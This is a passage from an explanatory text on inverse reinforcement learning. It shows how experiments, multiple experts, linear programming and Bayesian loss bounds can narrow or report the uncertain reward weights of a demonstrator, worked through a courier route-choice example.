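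Setting the value of stopping to zero is still an assumption. If readers have something better to do in the evening, stopping is worth more then, and the model's estimate of the value of reading in the evening will be lower. The price simulations could still be right, because a new price doesn't change what else readers could be doing. But predicting what would happen if a rival evening service closed would require knowing the value of stopping, which the researchers had set to zero.

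## What evidence would narrow the weights, and what can be reported meanwhile?

A normalisation or a prior fills a gap in the evidence with an assumption, but an observer who can see the expert make different choices can fill some of that gap with data.

More recordings on the same routes improve only the estimate of μ_E, so for a main-road rider who makes no mistakes, the ratio of the time weight to the safety weight could still be anywhere from 1:4 to 4:1. The range can narrow only if the rider faces a choice where the remaining weightings favor different options.

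### Closing one road and opening another

Suppose the main road closes for a week and the rider takes the highway. The highway is worth w₁ and the back streets w₂, so w₁ ≥ w₂. The main road then reopens, and later a ring road scoring (0.95, 0.5) opens beside it. The rider keeps to the main road, so

0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂ ≥ 0.95w₁ + 0.5w₂,

which simplifies to w₁ ≤ 2w₂.

| Rider's choice | Ratio of time weight to safety weight | Width of the cone |
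|---|---|---|
| Main road, from the original four options | 1/4 to 4 | 62° |
| Highway, with the main road closed | 1 to 4 | 31° |
| Main road, with the ring road open | 1 to 2 | 18° |

Two new choices have reduced the uncertainty from sixteenfold to twofold. The opposite choices would have helped too. For example, a rider who switched to the ring road would have a ratio between 2 and 4.

A planner who could open test routes could keep narrowing the range. A street scoring (0.9, 0.65) ties with the main road at a weight ratio of 1.5, so either choice would halve the remaining range.

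This reasoning assumes that the rider's weights stay the same, that the observer scores the new routes correctly, and that the rider knows about the ring road and always picks the best option. A rider who stayed on the main road out of habit would produce the same record. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and each choice may fall short of the best by up to 0.02, the ratio can lie between about 0.96 and 2.46. The upper limit moves much further than the lower one because the ring road resembles the main road, so the difference in their values changes slowly with the weights.

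### Choosing the experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far such experiments can go. They set aside harmless differences of scale and constant shifts, and call the rest of the ambiguity *experimental* because new environments can remove it. Their most powerful experimenter can make any action lead to any state, and sees the complete policy of an optimal agent. With d states, the experiment has two stages:

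1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. Each choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Many pairs fit into one environment, so about log₂ d environments are enough to find the best state, and a similar number find the worst.
2. In every other state, let the agent either stay or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is indifferent.

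An agent who is indifferent at α = 0.3 values that state 70% of the way from the worst to the best. The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add walls to a 10 by 10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many combinations of maze and settings gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 in some cell. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. More than one reward still fitted, so Amin and Singh used a version of Ng and Russell's rule to pick one.

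The later paper by Amin and colleagues changes the reward instead of the environment. The courier firm could do this with pay. Suppose the rider values a unit of time saved at €3 and a unit of safety at €1. The main road is then worth €3.20, the highway €3 and the back streets €1. A bonus of more than €0.20 would move the rider to the highway, and a bonus of more than €2.20 would move the rider to the back streets. The two switching points give two equations,

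0.8w₂ − 0.2w₁ = 0.20

0.8w₁ − 0.2w₂ = 2.20,

and their only solution is w = (3, 1). The firm learns the scale as well as the ratio because it knows the bonus in euros. If a switching point lies somewhere in a €4 range, ten offers, each in the middle of what remains, locate it to within half a cent. (A rider who notices that refusals bring higher offers has a reason to refuse, which the theory leaves out.)

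Amin and colleagues prove that when the learner can choose the tasks, the number of tasks it needs grows with log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states, because one task can test every state at once.

They get a weaker result when somebody else chooses the tasks. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights and acts on the weights at its centre. The expert gives a demonstration only when the learner's policy falls short by more than ε. Each demonstration rules out the weights on one side of a cut through the centre, and the learner fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d features, the learner makes at most

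2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For fifteen features and ε = 0.01, on a scale where each weight lies between −1 and 1, that is about 3,500.

This limit applies to mistakes, and the weights may remain unknown. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration without making another mistake or learning anything more about the weights. That would satisfy the trainer at the courier firm but not the transport planner.

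### Several environments or several experts

An observer who cannot run experiments may still find one expert working under different conditions, or several experts who share a reward. Cao and colleagues studied experts who follow the exponential choice rule with a known amount of randomness, λ. For a single policy π, they proved that the reward could be

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

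for any function v whatsoever, where T gives the transition probabilities. With n states, a complete record of one policy therefore leaves n free numbers.

A second environment gives a second expression for the same reward. Setting the two expressions equal produces linear equations for the unknown functions. If the transitions or the discount factors differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

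Observing a second courier with a different discount factor can help explain why the first often stops to charge an electric bike. Suppose the second courier has the same reward but cares much less about later deliveries. If charging is pleasant in itself, both couriers have a reason to stop. If it only makes later deliveries possible, the second courier will stop less often. The comparison fails if the couriers differ in how much they enjoy charging.

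Two environments can be enough here because choice probabilities carry more information than best choices do. The result therefore depends on the exponential rule, which gave a wrong ratio with high confidence for the careless rider in the previous section. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the reward.

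Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave a computable test for the requirement in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer builds a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors of two environments with n states each. The two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1 (the rank is the number of independent equations it contains).

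The test always fails when a problem has an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, whose changes are unaffected by the expert's actions or the other variables. Such variables are common in real problems. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify an unrestricted reward in these problems. At least part of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a bonus for dry days to the reward, regardless of what the rider did, would never change the rider's choice of route.

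The observer may therefore predict behaviour without identifying the reward. In a simulated grid with wind, observing four experts under different wind patterns did not determine the reward, but every reward that fitted their behaviour gave the right policy under new wind patterns. In general, the observer can predict behaviour in a new environment if watching another expert there would not narrow the possible rewards any further.

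Their result for weighted sums of features is the most encouraging for anyone who wants a short list of weights. They simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity, an exogenous variable, changes. With 400 states, the test for an unrestricted reward required a matrix of rank 799, but the matrix had a rank of only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, existing capital and investment, two experts were enough to recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly, including their scale. This recovery requires the right features, experts with identical weights, and a known λ.

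When the expert is responding to someone else, the observer may be able to create the different conditions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and its choices follow the exponential rule.

Suppose rangers are the leader, and poachers choose between a northern and a southern site based on the number of animals and the risk of meeting a patrol. If the rangers always split their time evenly, the risk is the same at both sites, and the poachers' choices contain no information about how much they fear being caught. Any other fixed split gives one equation with two unknown weights, and a second such split gives a second equation.

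In general, one fixed strategy can identify d weights only if the follower has at least d + 1 actions and those actions differ in enough directions. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in some games no fixed strategy provides enough information for the leader to plan well, however many responses the leader records. Their algorithm chooses strategies that draw out informative responses. After K rounds, with high probability, the leader's expected loss from planning with the learned weights is at most proportional to d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can improve the dependence on K. The guarantee covers the leader's performance, so weights that hardly affect the leader's best strategy may remain uncertain.

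### Reporting a range

Many observers have only their original recordings, but they can still report which weights fit. The conditions on an optimal expert's weights are all linear inequalities, so observers can find the limits of each ratio with *linear programming*, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under such conditions.

For the rider, the observer can set the weight on safety to 1 and find the smallest and largest weights on time saved that satisfy every inequality. The original data give a range of 0.25 to 4. Adding the inequalities from the closed road and the ring road narrows it to 1 to 2. Fifteen features form 105 pairs of weights, and each pair needs a minimum and a maximum, so there are 210 small problems to solve. This method works only if the weight set to 1 has to be positive. The rider who always takes the highway might give safety a zero or negative weight,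 so the observer should instead limit the size of the whole weight vector and report the range of each weight.

The inequalities have to cover every alternative the expert had, not just the policies that the matching algorithm has already found. In the projection run that starts from (0.6, 0.2), those policies give only the condition 0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂ ≥ 0. With the safety weight at 1, this allows any time weight of −3 or more, a far wider range than the true one.

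The observer can correct this without listing every policy:

1. Find the largest time weight that the current list allows, with some generous cap such as 10.
2. Find the best policy for the resulting weights.
3. If that policy beats the expert's, add it to the list and repeat. If not, the limit is correct.

In the example, the search first returns the cap of 10 as the upper limit. The highway is best under weights of (10, 1), and adding it lowers the upper limit to 4. Nothing beats the main road under (4, 1), so the search stops. Adding the back streets in the same way raises the lower limit from −3 to 0.25.

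Errors in the expert's estimated totals need to be handled separately. If traffic makes the estimate (0.79, 0.78) instead of (0.8, 0.8), the main road itself appears to score higher than the rider, and only zero weights satisfy all the inequalities. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, allowing a shortfall of 0.02 restores a range of about 0.20 to 0.81 for the weight on time saved, which is close to the true range. A careful report would state the tolerance and show how the range changes with it.

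It would also repeat the analysis on resampled demonstrations, which are data sets made by drawing recorded runs at random with replacement. This measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of recordings. If the rider's scores never vary, every resample gives the same totals and the same projection weights, so the error bars have zero width even though the ratio is still uncertain by a factor of sixteen.

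Running the matching algorithm from many starting policies is a useful check because it can show that the weights depend on the search. Agreement between runs, however, is only weak evidence that the expert's behaviour determines the weights. For example, the projection method finishes with equal weights whether it starts from the highway, the back streets or no delivery, so a report based on these three starts would make a ratio of 1:1 look reliable.

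### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

A planner may not need the exact ratio. The cycle lane from earlier, scoring 0.5 on time saved and 1 on safety, attracts the rider from the main road only if

0.5w₁ + w₂ > 0.8w₁ + 0.8w₂,

which means that w₁ is less than two thirds of w₂. The original range of 1/4 to 4 leaves this open. Once the rider has taken the highway during the closure, the ratio must be at least 1, so the rider would not use the cycle lane under any consistent weighting. The planner has an answer while the ratio is still uncertain by a factor of four, and would not have to wait for the ring road.

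Linear programming can check such predictions too. It can test whether the rider would ever prefer option A to option B by finding the largest value of w · (μ_A − μ_B) over the consistent weights. If that value is negative, the rider prefers B under all of them. If A scores higher under some consistent weights and B under others, the report should describe both possibilities. A designer who must act anyway needs a further rule, such as the worst-case or average-case rule that Lazzati and Metelli compare.

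### Limits on the loss

A trainer can also report a limit on how much a learned policy might lose, without settling on one set of weights. Brown and Niekum calculate this limit by drawing many rewards from a Bayesian posterior and computing how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for each one. They then report a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, with a small allowance for having drawn only a limited number of rewards.

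On 200 random grids, this limit and Syed and Schapire's were far apart after one demonstration, and the gap persisted as the number of demonstrations grew. Both limits apply here to policies from the projection method.

| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum's limit | Syed and Schapire's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

The older theory would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the limit on loss that Brown and Niekum got from one. Their limit was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials.

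A limit based only on feature totals can also rank policies badly. Brown and Niekum recorded one simulated drive that avoided collisions while changing lanes at random, then used it to judge three other drivers. Their feature-based limit for each driver is the largest difference from the recorded drive on any single feature.

| Driver | Collisions | Feature-based limit | Brown and Niekum's limit |
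|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-based limit ranks the safe driver last because that driver spends much more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and under the worst possible weights only time in that lane matters. Brown and Niekum's limit ranks the drivers by safety because the posterior gives little probability to rewards that would give the demonstrator no reason to avoid other cars.

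The limit's accuracy depends on how close to perfect the observer assumes the expert to be. Brown and Niekum tested this with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time. When their method assumed a nearly perfect expert, its limits were often lower than the true loss. When it assumed a less perfect one, its limits were accurate and still tighter than the feature-based limit. A report should therefore give the limit together with the prior and the assumption about how close to perfect the expert is.

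Trinh and colleagues use limits of this kind to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses them to choose which demonstration to ask for next. Both decisions depend on the environment for which the observer calculates the loss. On the original routes, a robot that always takes the main road loses nothing, so it could stop asking without learning more about the ratio. With the main road closed, the possible loss of 0.6 on the highway is a good reason to ask the rider for one more demonstration.
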